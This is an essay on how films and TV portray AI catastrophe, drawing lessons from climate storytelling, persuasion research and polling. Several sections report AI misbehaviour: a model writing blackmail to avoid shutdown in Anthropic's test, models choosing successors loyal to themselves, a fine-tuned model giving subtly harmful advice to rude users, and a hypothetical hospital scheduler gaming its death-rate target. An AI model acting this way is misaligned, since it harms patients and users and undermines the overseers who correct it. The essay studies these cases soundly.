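One way around the problem is to correct only mistakes that nearly everyone recognises. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is very unlikely can still accept that a dangerous machine would not have to be conscious, hate people or look human. A consultant could make these points to any writer without taking sides on how likely extinction is.

Some of these corrections don't require rebuilding the story. If a character says "It hates us", the writer can change the line to "It doesn't hate us. We're in its way." and keep the plot, the effects and the fight at the end. This is about as small a request as the passing mention of warming that Good Energy said it would welcome.

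But small corrections leave out most of what advocates care about. The revised line explains why a machine might kill people, but not whether companies can prevent it, whether they are going too fast or how likely any of it is. The correction also shows a writer what to avoid without suggesting a better story. A film that drops the robot body and the hatred still needs a source of conflict, and the Royal Society's report notes that stories without conflict struggle to hold an audience.

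Corrections can backfire if advocates make them too eagerly. Skluug warns that someone who says the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describes machines wiping out humanity, will sound confused or evasive. It would be safer to say which parts of the film are fantasy and which resemble a real concern.

### Could a film show the disagreement itself?

A writer could instead include the dispute in the story. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) introduces a video that does something close to this. The video dramatizes a version of the fictional scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which an AI company makes a fateful decision, and also presents some of the most important criticisms of the book. The presenter, Aric, tells viewers that he still found the book compelling and ended up more worried than when he started.

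This is harder in a feature film, because the ending usually shows who was right. If the AI attacks in the last act, the character who called the danger exaggerated looks foolish, however good her reasons were, and if nothing happens, the worried character looks hysterical. A writer could end the film before anyone knows, or leave the machine's intentions unclear for as long as *Ex Machina* does, but studios may not want an unresolved ending.

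The writer also has to decide who takes part in the argument. A debate between someone who expects extinction and someone who expects paradise would leave out the people in Nature's account who think both predictions are distractions from what companies are doing now. Climate advocates have good reason to object when a film presents a scientist and a denier as having equally strong cases. But on AI catastrophe, it is accurate to show qualified people on opposing sides, as long as the film doesn't suggest there are only two sides.

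Showing the disagreement is therefore more honest for a film or series centred on AI, while correcting shared errors is more practical for a script that already has a rogue machine. Good Energy could make the same simple request of almost any script, but neither of these approaches gives advocates an equivalent for AI.

### One hospital, three storylines

A hospital drama shows how much the advice depends on the story. In the simplest version, the emergency department is full of people with heatstroke in May. A nurse who is running out of ice packs says, "We never used to get these before July." Nobody mentions carbon dioxide, and the episode returns to a storyline about the surgeon's divorce.

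The familiar AI version is set in the same hospital after it installs an AI system to run the building. The system becomes conscious, decides that patients are inefficient, locks the doors and starts switching off ventilators. A brave doctor crawls through a service duct to the server room and shuts the system down. The writer could write this without speaking to anyone, because every part of it has already appeared in other films.

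In a third version, a hospital uses an AI system to schedule operations, and managers tell it to reduce the share of surgical patients who die. Last year the hospital operated on 900 fairly healthy patients, of whom 18 died, and 100 frail patients, of whom 20 died, so the death rate was 3.8%. The system finds that the rate falls when frail patients wait longer, because many become too ill for surgery and drop off the list. It therefore keeps requesting more tests for them. Soon the hospital operates only on the 900 healthier patients, the rate drops to 2%, and the managers celebrate. But 40 of the 100 frail patients die at home, so total deaths have risen from 38 to 58. A junior doctor notices that her sickest patients never reach the top of the list.

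| Storyline | What the writer needs to find out | Who could help | Where experts might disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatwave | How heat makes people ill, and whether early heat is becoming more common there | An emergency doctor and a climate scientist | Very little, if the line is about heatwaves in general |
| Rogue AI | What a building system could control, and why it would attack | A hospital engineer and AI researchers with different views | The motive, the machine's power and whether any of this could happen |
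| Surgical target | How hospitals count deaths, and how software could change the waiting list | A surgeon, a hospital statistician and an AI engineer | Little at first, but a lot if the system hides its method or resists correction |

The surgical story avoids all five conventions except perhaps the single villain, and its logic is standard in discussions of AI safety. Futurism's *What is AI?* gives the example of a car told to reach the airport as fast as possible, which obeys so literally that its passenger arrives covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. The hospital version is less funny but easier to believe, because the system needs only a badly chosen target and some control over a list to cause harm.

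People who disagree about AI catastrophe could all work on this script. A safety researcher would see a small case of misalignment. A sceptic could answer that the managers chose a foolish target and that human staff might have cheated the same way. A critic of the industry would ask who sold the software and why nobody checked what happened to the frail patients. The writer can give each view to a different character without deciding which is right.

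The disagreement becomes serious if the junior doctor changes the target and the system works around her. Some researchers would regard that as the most important scene in the episode, and others would call it far-fetched. A consultant should tell the writer that experts disagree about this scene, and let the writer decide whether to include it. If the story stops before the system resists anyone, many viewers will remember it as a story about bad hospital management.

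## Can new stories correct what earlier stories taught?

Stories can change what people believe, but the change is usually small and often fades within weeks. No one appears to have tested whether a more accurate film about AI can replace the beliefs that viewers took from earlier films. The closest evidence comes from television storylines about guns and mental health. The gun storylines changed viewers' beliefs, though gun owners, who had the most reason to resist, changed theirs less than other viewers did. Stories about AI may also affect AI itself, because companies train language models on text that includes fiction.

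### How a story persuades

Narrative persuasion is a change in beliefs or attitudes that comes from following a story rather than hearing an argument. Psychologists attribute much of it to transportation, or absorption in a story. Viewers who are anxious about whether the heroine will escape the building aren't looking for flaws in the film's account of AI. They may also be less wary of persuasion, because they came for a thriller and don't expect a lesson.

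*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) tested how absorption in a story relates to readers' beliefs, using a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a young girl at a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more closely their beliefs matched the story, and the fewer false notes they noticed in it. Calling the story fiction instead of fact made little difference.

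*Meta-Analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pooled dozens of studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and holding the beliefs it promoted. This means that a typical person exposed to the story would agree with its message more strongly than about 63% of people who hadn't been, compared with 50% if stories had no effect. The effect is small, but it is nearly three times as large as the effect of consensus messages on belief in scientific facts.

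A new story's correction may not last. In *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues had people read short climate fiction and found small changes in their beliefs about warming. A month later, the changes were no longer statistically significant. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007), Appel and Richter found instead that a story's effects on readers' beliefs grew over two weeks, possibly because readers remembered a claim for longer than they remembered that it came from a story.

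### Is an existing picture harder to change?

A sitcom that mentions climate change adds a topic the show had left out, whereas a film that tries to correct the usual picture of AI has to compete with what viewers already remember. Research on false information suggests that this is difficult.

In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers went on blaming the paint. Fewer did so when the correction came with another explanation, such as arson. By the same logic, a film that merely tells viewers that machines don't hate people doesn't explain why the machines are dangerous. Viewers need another explanation, such as a machine pursuing a badly chosen goal, or they may go back to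 assuming that the machines hate people.

Films can also override accurate information. In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (Butler, Zaromb and colleagues, 2009), students read accurate history texts and watched clips from Hollywood films on the same events. When a clip contradicted the text, students often recalled the film's version. A general warning that films contain mistakes didn't help much, but a warning about the specific mistake did. A consultant would therefore do better to correct a specific error than to tell audiences to distrust science fiction.

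These experiments concern facts that people had accepted as true. It is less clear that films have left viewers with firm beliefs about AI, since someone can remember the Terminator vividly without expecting such a machine to exist. Many of the opinions people do have about AI already suit the advocates. In the survey behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 42% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and only 17% a positive one. Advocates want people who are already uneasy to understand a different reason for unease, which could be easier than winning over a climate sceptic.

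Teaching viewers about a new subject is also difficult, because they can forget what they learn. *Communicating Health Information Through the Entertainment Media* (Brodie, Foehr and colleagues, 2001) reports surveys of viewers of the hospital drama *ER* before and after an episode that mentioned HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer. The share who had heard of HPV rose from 24% to 47% in the week after the episode, then fell to 38% over the next five weeks. About 40% of the gain disappeared, even though most viewers had no earlier idea of HPV to unlearn.

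The research therefore supports only part of the assumption. A false claim is hard to correct once people have accepted it, but no study has directly compared correcting a familiar portrayal of AI with introducing a subject viewers had never considered.

### What AI fiction has done to its audiences

Most studies of AI fiction compare what people watch with what they think, and the results are mixed. *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No* (Young and Carpenter, 2018) found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (Sundar, Waddell and Jung, 2016) surveyed 379 older adults and found that those who remembered more robots from films were less anxious about robots.

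Neither correlation shows that films caused these attitudes. People who already like technology may watch more science fiction, and people who already dislike killer robots may remember the films that confirm their view. Young and Carpenter also ran an experiment in which only some respondents answered questions about popular culture before giving their opinions on weapons. Among keen viewers, answering those questions first strengthened the link between watching the films and opposing the weapons. This suggests that films can influence people's answers when they are fresh in mind, but it doesn't show that watching them created the opinion.

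Baker, Scott and Toprac (2021), in *Public Understanding of Artificial Intelligence through Entertainment Media*, investigated whether misleading portrayals explain the public's negative views of AI. They published their results, from focus groups and an online survey of Americans, with Karim Nader in 2022. People who thought entertainment showed AI realistically were more likely to imagine AI as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as a tool for surveillance or a threat to jobs. Films may have given them these ideas, but the survey can't rule out that people who already imagined AI this way found the films realistic.

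*Science Fiction Reduces the Eeriness of Android Robots* (Mara and Appel, 2015) describes a small experiment in which 75 people encountered Telenoid, a humanlike robot, after reading a science fiction story about it, an ordinary information text or nothing. Those who had read the story found the robot less eerie. This suggests that a story can change how people react to a machine, but feeling comfortable near a robot is very different from understanding why a machine might pursue the wrong goal.

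Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether a new story corrects what earlier ones taught. They could randomly assign people to watch a film about a robot uprising, a film about a misaligned AI system without a robot body, or an unrelated drama. They would then ask viewers how worried they were and, more importantly, why they thought an AI system might be dangerous, and repeat the questions a month later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups, they would need about 390 people in each, or roughly 1,200 in total. Some would drop out before the second survey, so they would have to recruit more at the start.

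Trippenbach and colleagues cite evidence that *Black Mirror* influences public discussion of technology, but there appears to be no published audience experiment on the recent films *The Final Reckoning*, *M3GAN 2.0* and *Mercy*, or on the documentary *The AI Doc*. According to Slashdot, 6,948 people had signed on the documentary's website by early April 2026. Some of them presumably agreed with the film before they saw it, so the number is weak evidence that the film persuaded people.

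Howell's *Lights, Camera… Action?* (2011) surveyed people before they saw the climate film *The Age of Stupid*, immediately afterwards and again 10 to 14 weeks later. Viewers were more concerned and more motivated to act immediately after the film, but those increases had gone by the final survey. A study of *The AI Doc* that surveyed audiences only as they left the cinema could easily overstate the film's lasting effect.

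### Guns and mental health on television

The Norman Lear Center, which ran the climate script count, has also studied storylines on subjects about which the public holds mistaken or stigmatising beliefs. *Shooting Straight* (Giaccardi, Van Valkenburgh and colleagues, 2022) examined 250 episodes of 33 television dramas for gun myths, including the beliefs that mental illness causes most gun violence and that armed civilians can stop a shooting.

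About six in ten episodes involved guns, but the myths hardly ever appeared. Only five of the 757 characters who carried guns had mental health problems, and civilians intervened in an active shooting in eight episodes. Gun safety was also rare, and fewer than a tenth of the episodes with guns showed secure storage. Television needed to add safety scenes more than it needed to correct myths, so gun safety is only a partial precedent for AI.

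The experiment is more helpful. In August 2021, 3,358 American adults watched a clip of 9 to 13 minutes from one of three medical dramas. In the *Grey's Anatomy* clip, a child finds a badly stored gun and shoots a playmate. In the *New Amsterdam* clip, a school drill that simulated an attack has traumatised a child. A *Chicago Med* clip without guns served as the control. Nearly half the participants came from households with a gun, well above the national share, which let the researchers compare owners with other people.

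| Belief | Who answered | Average after the gun story | Average after the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gun at home makes me safer (*Grey's Anatomy*) | Gun owners | 3.95 | 4.02 |
| A gun at home makes me safer (*Grey's Anatomy*) | Others | 2.82 | 3.05 |
| Announced drills with simulated violence work (*New Amsterdam*) | Gun owners | 3.08 | 3.38 |
| Announced drills with simulated violence work (*New Amsterdam*) | Others | 2.83 | 3.30 |

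The story about a gun at home had little effect on gun owners' views, and the effect was not statistically significant. But the story about school drills changed their views about two-thirds as much as it changed other people's. Since almost all American public schools hold such drills, this is fairly good evidence that a story can change opinions about something familiar, at least for the duration of a survey.

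Viewers who felt that a story was trying to manipulate them, a feeling psychologists call reactance, generally learned less from it and accepted fewer of its messages. The *Grey's Anatomy* clip, in which one doctor confronts another about owning a gun, provoked more reactance than the other two clips. AI advocates may face less such resistance, because few people feel personally attacked by a film's message that killer robots are unrealistic. But someone whose job depends on AI might well feel attacked by one that their employer should stop.

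Giaccardi and colleagues report no later survey, so it is unclear whether the effects lasted. Everytown for Gun Safety Support Fund, which campaigns against gun violence, supported the work and had an interest in showing that such storylines succeed.

Mental health is closer to the AI case, because advocates wanted to replace stigmatising portrayals with better ones. USC Annenberg's *New research finds an increase in positive portrayals of mental health* describes a Lear Center study that compared scripts from before and after the 2021 release of a guide for writers. Mentions of mental health terms rose by 39%, and derogatory language fell by 15%. The newer scripts came from 2021 and 2022, during the pandemic, when people were talking more about mental health anyway, so the comparison can't show how much of the change, if any, came from the guide.

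The study also examined the audiences of 13 storylines that had drawn on experts or followed good practice. Viewers knew more about mental health, attached less stigma to people in treatment and were more willing to seek help. The Los Angeles Times article *Two studies find an increase in mental health portrayals on TV* reports the researchers' finding that viewers of *Couples Therapy*, a documentary series about real therapy sessions, were more likely to discuss mental health and look for information about it than similar people who hadn't watched it.

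Unlike the gun study, this one didn't randomly assign people to watch. People who choose to watch hours of other people's therapy probably already viewed therapy favourably, and matching them with similar non-viewers can't completely remove that difference. MTV Entertainment Studios commissioned the research, and several of the programmes belonged to its parent company. Neither account mentions a follow-up, so this study doesn't show whether the effects lasted either.

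The most transferable finding may be that viewers who felt a kind of friendship with a character, such as the therapist Paige in the comedy *UnPrisoned*, had less stigma and were more willing to seek help. A recurring character who works on AI safety, and whom viewers like for other reasons, might do more to correct the usual picture of AI than a single lecture about robots. This is a guess, because the finding comes from a different subject.

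### Do familiar films help or hurt?

Most people have already seen a machine refuse an order in a film, so a writer can spend less time explaining that idea and go straight to why the machine refuses. HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* is an especially useful example because he starts out polite and helpful.

But the same films make warnings easy to dismiss. If an engineer says that an AI might resist being switched off, an official can tell her she has been watching too much television. This is a bad argument, since an idea can appear in fiction and still be true. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in 1914, three decades before anyone built one. But the reply can still work socially, because people don't want their colleagues to think they believe in the Terminator.

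Climate advocates have faced a similar problem. *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) showed an ice age arriving within days, an absurd premise that critics could mock. Climate scientists could reply with temperature records. Until recently, people worried about losing control of AI had only laboratory tests and arguments, but they can now point to the attack on Hugging Face, as Engagious did in its second round of tests.

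People can also dismiss warnings about AI for reasons that have nothing to do with fictional robots. Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* quotes a critic who calls the warning that today's children won't reach middle age "nothing but performance". A film free of science fiction clichés would still not satisfy someone who thinks its experts are promoting fear.

### Can fiction be evidence?

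In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that when he brings up advanced AI, people often respond by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He objects because screenwriters choose events to make a good story, not to sample possible futures. A thousand films about rebellious machines would therefore not be evidence that machines will rebel.

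Yudkowsky thinks people treat films a little like history. They don't believe that Skynet exists, but they reason as if they had watched a real case on some other planet. Vivid events come to mind easily, and people tend to judge such events more probable. The film also influences what people discuss. If someone says that AI will be like *The Terminator* and a researcher spends ten minutes explaining why it won't, they haven't used that time to discuss possibilities that no screenwriter has considered.

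His argument applies to accurate films as well. The story of the hospital whose scheduling system delays frail patients follows sound logic, but it is invented, and a viewer shouldn't conclude from it that hospitals are full of such systems. A hopeful film likewise isn't evidence that everything will turn out well. Advocates can't consistently dismiss *The Terminator* as fiction and then cite their own film as a reason to worry.

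Stories can still prompt questions that people then need evidence to answer. Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016) tells how Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether this could really happen. A week later, the general told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. The general's inquiry gave Reagan a reason to act, and he signed a directive on computer security in 1984.

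Yudkowsky accepts some uses of fiction. His book with Nate Soares includes an invented scenario that illustrates their argument but isn't meant as proof.

In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, researchers made up the company, the affair and the threat of shutdown, but the model did write the blackmail. The result is evidence of what the model does in such a situation, but little evidence of how often the situation would arise. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", including policymakers who had never thought about the risk.

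Most viewers don't have a general to consult, which weakens this defence. Green and Brock found that readers absorbed beliefs from a story even when they knew it was fiction, so audiences may not distinguish as clearly as philosophers do between a story as a prompt for inquiry and a story as proof. A film that raises a question about AI depends on journalists, researchers or officials to answer it honestly.

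### When AI models learn from stories about AI

A film about climate change has no direct effect on the climate, but a story about AI could have a small effect on AI, because language models learn by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection that includes novels, scripts and reviews. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) finds that fiction in the training data significantly affects how models generate characters. Some researchers fear that a model trained on many stories about treacherous machines will learn to predict treachery from an AI and act that way itself, a problem they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

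In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training several small language models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, including villains such as HAL. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in risky situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

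The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible actions, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or to the model itself. The extra training text included documents that matched some of these questions, but none that matched the ones drawn from a textbook.

| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, textbook questions |
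|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and the extra bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions. The ordinary model was not far from random guessing, which would produce 50% bad choices.

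The results became stranger after further training to make the models helpful and harmless. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI still did best, with 9% bad choices, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on documents about bad AI throughout its training made only 21% bad choices, so it now also did better than the ordinary model. When the researchers added the documents about bad AI only near the end of the original training, the harm persisted, at about 43%. Timing evidently matters, and training on stories about bad AI doesn't always make a model behave worse.

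Tice and colleagues also tested fiction, which is more relevant to screenwriters. They rewrote old novels to include a kind AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories were far less effective than the targeted documents. The researchers suggest this is because the documents resembled the test questions more closely and because most of the text in fiction is about plot, scenery and other characters.

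OpenAI's researchers then trained a much larger model on some of the same documents. Their paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, reports that the documents changed answers to similar multiple-choice questions, but that the effect mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. When the model acted as an agent, it behaved about the same whether its training documents described good AI, bad AI or neither. On some tests, the version trained on documents about bad AI behaved better. The researchers had trained the models in reasoning but not in safety, so a commercial product might respond differently.

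Anthropic reached a more favourable conclusion about stories. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that Claude used blackmail in tests because its safety training had not covered such situations, so it drew on what it had learned about AI characters, most likely from science fiction. They trained versions of Claude on invented stories about admirable AIs and on documents about the company's written principles. Training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

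This is good evidence that purpose-written stories can help, but weaker evidence that films caused the problem. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation. To test it directly, the company would have to remove the science fiction from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the blackmail stopped. Tice and colleagues came closer to this test with their filter, but it also removed news and research about AI.

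Even stories without an AI can influence a model. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after someone insults him. The trained model gave subtly harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. Models picked up traits more readily from characters who resembled a helpful assistant. If that holds for films, the courteous HAL might be a worse influence than the Terminator, though the experiment's stories were only 500 to 1,000 words long and had no clear plot.

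The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI catastrophe, argues that writers shouldn't worry that stories about misbehaving AI will make real AI misbehave. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* says that later training shapes a model's behaviour more than the text it is first trained on, that one more story makes little difference, and that companies can filter out stories they consider harmful. OpenAI's results support the first point. Anthropic's experience suggests an exception, because a model may act like characters from its early training text in situations that later training doesn't cover.

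The second point is hard to dispute for a single film. Films reach language models mainly as text, through scripts, subtitles, plot summaries and reviews. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens, or pieces of words, to the main stage of training. A 20,000-word screenplay contains roughly 27,000 tokens, so it would take about 185,000 screenplays to match that. A hit film has a larger share of the training text because it also generates thousands of reviews and online arguments, but no one appears to have measured how any real film or script affects a model.

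Advocates therefore have little reason to soften a warning for the sake of the models, since an AI company can remove a script from its training data far more easily than anyone can persuade Hollywood to stop writing AI villains. A cautious writer could still borrow from the documents that worked best, which often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, but human viewers might find such a scene reassuring.

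## What could an AI storyline ask viewers to do?

A character who worries about the climate can put solar panels on her roof, eat less beef or vote for someone who promises to cut emissions. A character who worries about AI catastrophe has fewer options, because a few companies and governments make most of the decisions that matter. Writers could most easily ask viewers to support regulation, which most Americans already want. Other actions, such as an engineer resigning from an AI company, would make better scenes, but advocates agree less about them.

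### What a worried character can do

One roof of solar panels has no measurable effect on global temperature, and the public seems to know it. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026), far fewer of the people who saw at least some harm from climate change thought ordinary Americans could make a big difference than thought companies or the federal government could. Solar panels are at least visible, but progress in AI safety can be hard to see. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay written soon after the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development, notes that success may just mean understanding neural networks slightly better, or getting through another year without a disaster. The essay still recommends giving people small steps to take now, because they build a habit of acting.

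Such steps are hard to find for AI. In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Ron Theusch, the truck driver who pictured self-driving trucks on the interstate, also said he could do nothing to control AI. A script could show a family agreeing on a password in case a scammer clones someone's voice. That is as easy to film as a solar panel, but it only protects against a present harm.

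American voters had a more direct way to act in November 2026, through local ballot contests over data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 contests. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) adds that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. Cato, a libertarian think tank, opposes a national ban. A town meeting about a data centre would work well on television because neighbours can argue and the audience soon learns who won. However, many objections concerned electricity bills and water, so the votes are weak evidence of fear of catastrophe. If a town rejects a data centre, the developer may also just build it elsewhere.

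It is unclear how much AI mattered to voters in other races. According to Mills, the pollster Brent Buchanan told a *Newsweek* webinar that only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote. In another poll, cited in *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Both figures can be right, because voters can consider many issues important but have to choose one when asked for their main reason.

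The most widely backed request is to support regulation. In an October 2026 poll, two-thirds of Americans said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Advocates and some company leaders also want new laws, but they disagree about what to accept in return. *The Flood* argues that most members of the coalition against light regulation, including child-safety groups and labour unions, would reject a deal in which narrow federal safety rules replaced state AI laws. A character can therefore say that someone should regulate these companies, but if she endorses a particular bill, the writer is taking sides. A story that ends happily with a new law may also strike viewers as naive, since 67% of Americans have little or no confidence that their government could regulate AI effectively (The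 Next Web, 2026).

### Should the engineer resign?

Refusing to work on a dangerous system is much more dramatic than writing to a senator, but advocates openly disagree about it. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) opposes the view that AI companies and their employees should stop now whatever their competitors do, which he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). He describes two other plans. In the first, campaigners win a global pause in AI development, ideally lasting decades. In the second, which he considers a dangerous but necessary backup, the most careful companies stay ahead of their rivals, then slow down together and use the time this gives them to make AI safe. He objects that SURA damages the backup plan, which depends on having careful people inside the leading companies.

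*Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* replies that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should normally stop, and that quitting while raising the alarm works. It also says the two sides differ less in practice than they appear to. Both support campaigning for a global pause.

A writer might want the engineer to leave a reckless company for a responsible one, but advocates disagree about whether any company deserves that description. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which publishes Hiscott and Hendrycks's newsletter, released a statement declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories included Nobel laureates and people who want AI to advance faster as well as people who want it to slow down, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*

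Whistleblowing probably divides advocates less, since an employee can report a hidden danger whether or not she then resigns. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the freedom to raise concerns without retaliation. A whistleblower needs a journalist to check her story and colleagues to support her. She also needs members of the public to demand an investigation, which viewers could do even though few of them will ever be able to leak a safety report.

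An AI storyline could be about collective action, which *Notes from the other existential risk* argues AI safety lacks. The essay, published in August 2026 by someone who has spent most of their career on climate, borrows the philosopher Roman Krznaric's argument that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old ones. AI already has policy proposals, and the Hugging Face attack was something like a crisis. But climate change had crises and ideas for years, and things changed only when people outside the expert community began to strike, sue and campaign for divestment. A story about AI could show the equivalent, such as parents and union members who discover they have the same complaint.

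### Does it help that so few people decide?

*Notes from the other existential risk* also suggests that AI may be easier to govern than greenhouse gases, because it involves only a handful of leading companies and "a dozen or two states" rather than billions of emitters. Events in November 2026 give this some support. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

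But Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei wrote that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. An AI agreement may also need to be stricter than a climate one. If a country ignores a climate treaty, warming gets somewhat worse but other countries' cuts still help, whereas a single company that ignores an AI agreement could build the system the others agreed not to build.

Suppose each company has a 90% chance of keeping its promise, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all of them keep it is 59% with five companies and 12% with twenty. Real companies watch one another, so their choices aren't independent, but the example shows why the number of companies matters. *Notes from the other existential risk* itself quotes researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, who warn that development becomes harder to control as the number of developers grows.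 The advantage of having few companies may therefore be temporary.

A few rich companies and investors can also resist regulation more easily than billions of consumers can. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, and that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Democrats won nearly all the statewide races in Texas anyway. But Democrats did well nationally that year, so this doesn't prove that the money will fail next time.

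The small number of people making the main decisions about AI is mostly an advantage for a screenwriter. A series can put the heads of the main companies and a few officials in one room and show each deciding whether to trust the others. It is harder to include someone like the viewer in those scenes.

### Do the promised benefits make restraint harder to argue for?

The essay also argues that AI companies promise enormous benefits, whereas nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. This understates what climate advocates faced. Fossil fuels already heated homes and moved food, so advocates were asking people to change things they relied on. But cleaner substitutes now often provide the same benefits at a lower price. According to *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, safe AI is unlikely ever to be cheaper than unsafe AI, which would make it harder to persuade people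 to accept restraint.

Most Americans seem unconvinced by the promises made about AI. In the October poll reported by The Pulse of NH, 57% called AI bad for society. Only 20% saw a big chance that it would make people more productive, and 13% that it would create many new jobs. But half said AI was good for them personally, so a film that treats every use of it as sinister will contradict many viewers' experience.

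Medicine and competition with China are stronger arguments for continuing to develop AI. CBS News found that most Americans hoped AI would bring medical and scientific breakthroughs and wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, but many wanted to slow it down. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving quickly to stay ahead of countries like China.

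The promised benefits are therefore a serious obstacle to a story that asks viewers to stop AI, but less of one to a story that asks them to slow AI down. A fair script would give the case for speed to a sympathetic character, such as a father whose daughter has a disease that AI might help to cure, and make it painful for the audience when someone tells him to wait.

### Is AI risk a partisan issue?

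Climate change divides Americans by party far more than AI does. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) allow a rough comparison with the surveys already mentioned. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, reports a September poll by Politico and Public First that classified people as left or right by their 2024 presidential vote.

| View, 2026 | Democrats or left | Republicans or right | Gap in points |
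|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity is the main cause of warming (Gallup) | 90% | 28% | 62 |
| Government does too little on climate (Pew Research Center) | 87% | 31% | 56 |
| Government does too little to regulate AI (The Pulse of NH) | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| High risk that AI leads to human extinction (The Pulse of NH) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI development should pause (The Blaze) | 58% | 44% | 14 |

The partisan gap on AI may be growing. In 2021 and 2023, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was about 15 points higher among Republicans than Democrats, according to Tech Brew (2025). By 2025 the shares were equal. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but that Democrats' opinions have since worsened while Republicans' have improved. Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and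 many Democrats campaigned against the technology industry in the midterms.

Climate change was once less partisan too. Gallup found in 2001 that 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed human activity for warming, a 20-point gap that has since tripled. Most partisan gaps on AI are now about 20 points or smaller. The survey questions differ and AI need not follow the same path, but today's broad agreement may not last.

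In online discussions, some people worried about AI warn that comparing it with climate change could make AI safety a left-wing cause that Republicans automatically oppose. The warning is untested but plausible, since 71% of Republicans told Gallup that the news exaggerates global warming. Advocates can avoid most of this risk by copying the climate campaign's methods without mentioning climate change in scripts. The association may be harder to avoid behind the scenes, because Hollywood, Health & Society already advises writers on both subjects.

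The choice of action also affects whether a storyline appeals to viewers of both parties. A character who campaigns for a Democratic senator will lose some viewers at once. Data centres are a more neutral setting, since 58% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats in the October poll opposed a new one in their community. A story about racing China is more likely to divide the audience. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans, but only 34% of Democrats, thought it important for the United States to be the AI leader.

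### Are audiences tired of the end of the world?

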